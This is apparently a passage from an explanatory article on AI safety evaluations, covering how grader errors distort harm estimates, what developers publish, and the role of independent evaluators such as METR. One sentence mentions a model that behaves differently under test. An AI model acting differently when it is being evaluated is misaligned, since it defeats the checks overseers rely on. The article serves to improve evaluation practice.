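A confidence interval can also leave out the grader's errors. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) in an international series, recommends intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a score of 83 out of 100, with an interval from 74% to 89%, which accounts only for the choice of questions. In the running example, 400 flags in 1,000 replies give an interval of 37% to 43%, far above the true rate of 16.7%. The post separately asks evaluators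 to disclose the grader's instructions and version, and how far humans audited its verdicts.

A short statement can cover most of this, and for the prediction-powered example it might read: "The grader flagged 40% of 10,000 replies. Two chemists independently labelled a further 200 replies, chosen at random from the same model and attack, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader caught 32 of the 35 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 52 of the 165 harmless ones. We estimate that 17% of replies were harmful (95% interval 12% to 21%)."

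The team should choose the correction method before seeing the results. The same test can produce 40%, 17.5%, 16.8% or 15.5% depending on the method, and a developer would be drawn to the lowest. Fiedler warns against picking the most favourable estimate and recommends weakening the claim when the grader discriminates poorly.

### What developers recommend and publish

Much of this matches developers' own advice. In its November 2026 guidance, Anthropic accepts that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and defines a safety evaluation as one that measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. Under this definition, a grader that records only whether the model complied measures only part of what it should.

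Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million programme of grants to outside researchers, gives more specific advice. It tells researchers to check graders against expert labels and report the agreement, read a sample of conversations by hand, and involve clinicians, particularly on borderline cases. It lists a model grading itself or a related model as a common fault. It also suggests at least 100 different items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simpler tests. A hundred items would be too few to measure a grader's errors well, because if 17% of the replies were harmful, the estimate of t would rest on about 17 cases.

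These conditions apply to other people's research, and companies' own reports have often fallen short of them. McCaslin and colleagues found that reports on new models frequently omitted basic details of method. Some companies also altered published tests. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI changed a laboratory-protocol test from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test more realistic, but open-ended answers need a grader, so the result also came to depend on the grader's accuracy. The assessment by McCaslin and colleagues dates from 2025, so it can't show whether this year's reports are better. Readers can check a report by looking for the grader's name, the qualifications of whoever checked the grader and the number of cases they labelled.

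When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. The grader's error rates would seldom need to be withheld, since knowing that a grader missed 3 of 35 harmful replies doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

### What outside evaluators add

Companies are now giving outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to its own employees'. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its requirements for evaluators include independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate, and expertise in assessing advanced models, such as knowing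 how evaluations can go wrong.

Independent reviewers are more likely to publish unwelcome findings than a company reviewing itself. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR had access to unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could still be low even if the argument was inadequate, but Anthropic would have had little reason to publish that conclusion about its own report.

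*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the independence of AI safety evaluation and the state of its science. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge how independent they are.

Using an independent evaluator also doesn't correct a grader's errors. If an outside team reruns the example test with the same grader, it will get 40% again, and the agreement between the two teams may make the wrong figure more convincing. The expertise Anthropic describes is in testing AI models, which helps an evaluator notice a missing control or a model that behaves differently under test. It doesn't enable them to spot a wrong temperature in a protocol, which takes knowledge of the subject. SecureBio can supply that knowledge in biology, but a test about explosives or psychiatric crises needs specialists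 in those fields. An agreement with an outside evaluator should state who will label the replies and what they are trained in, as well as who pays them.
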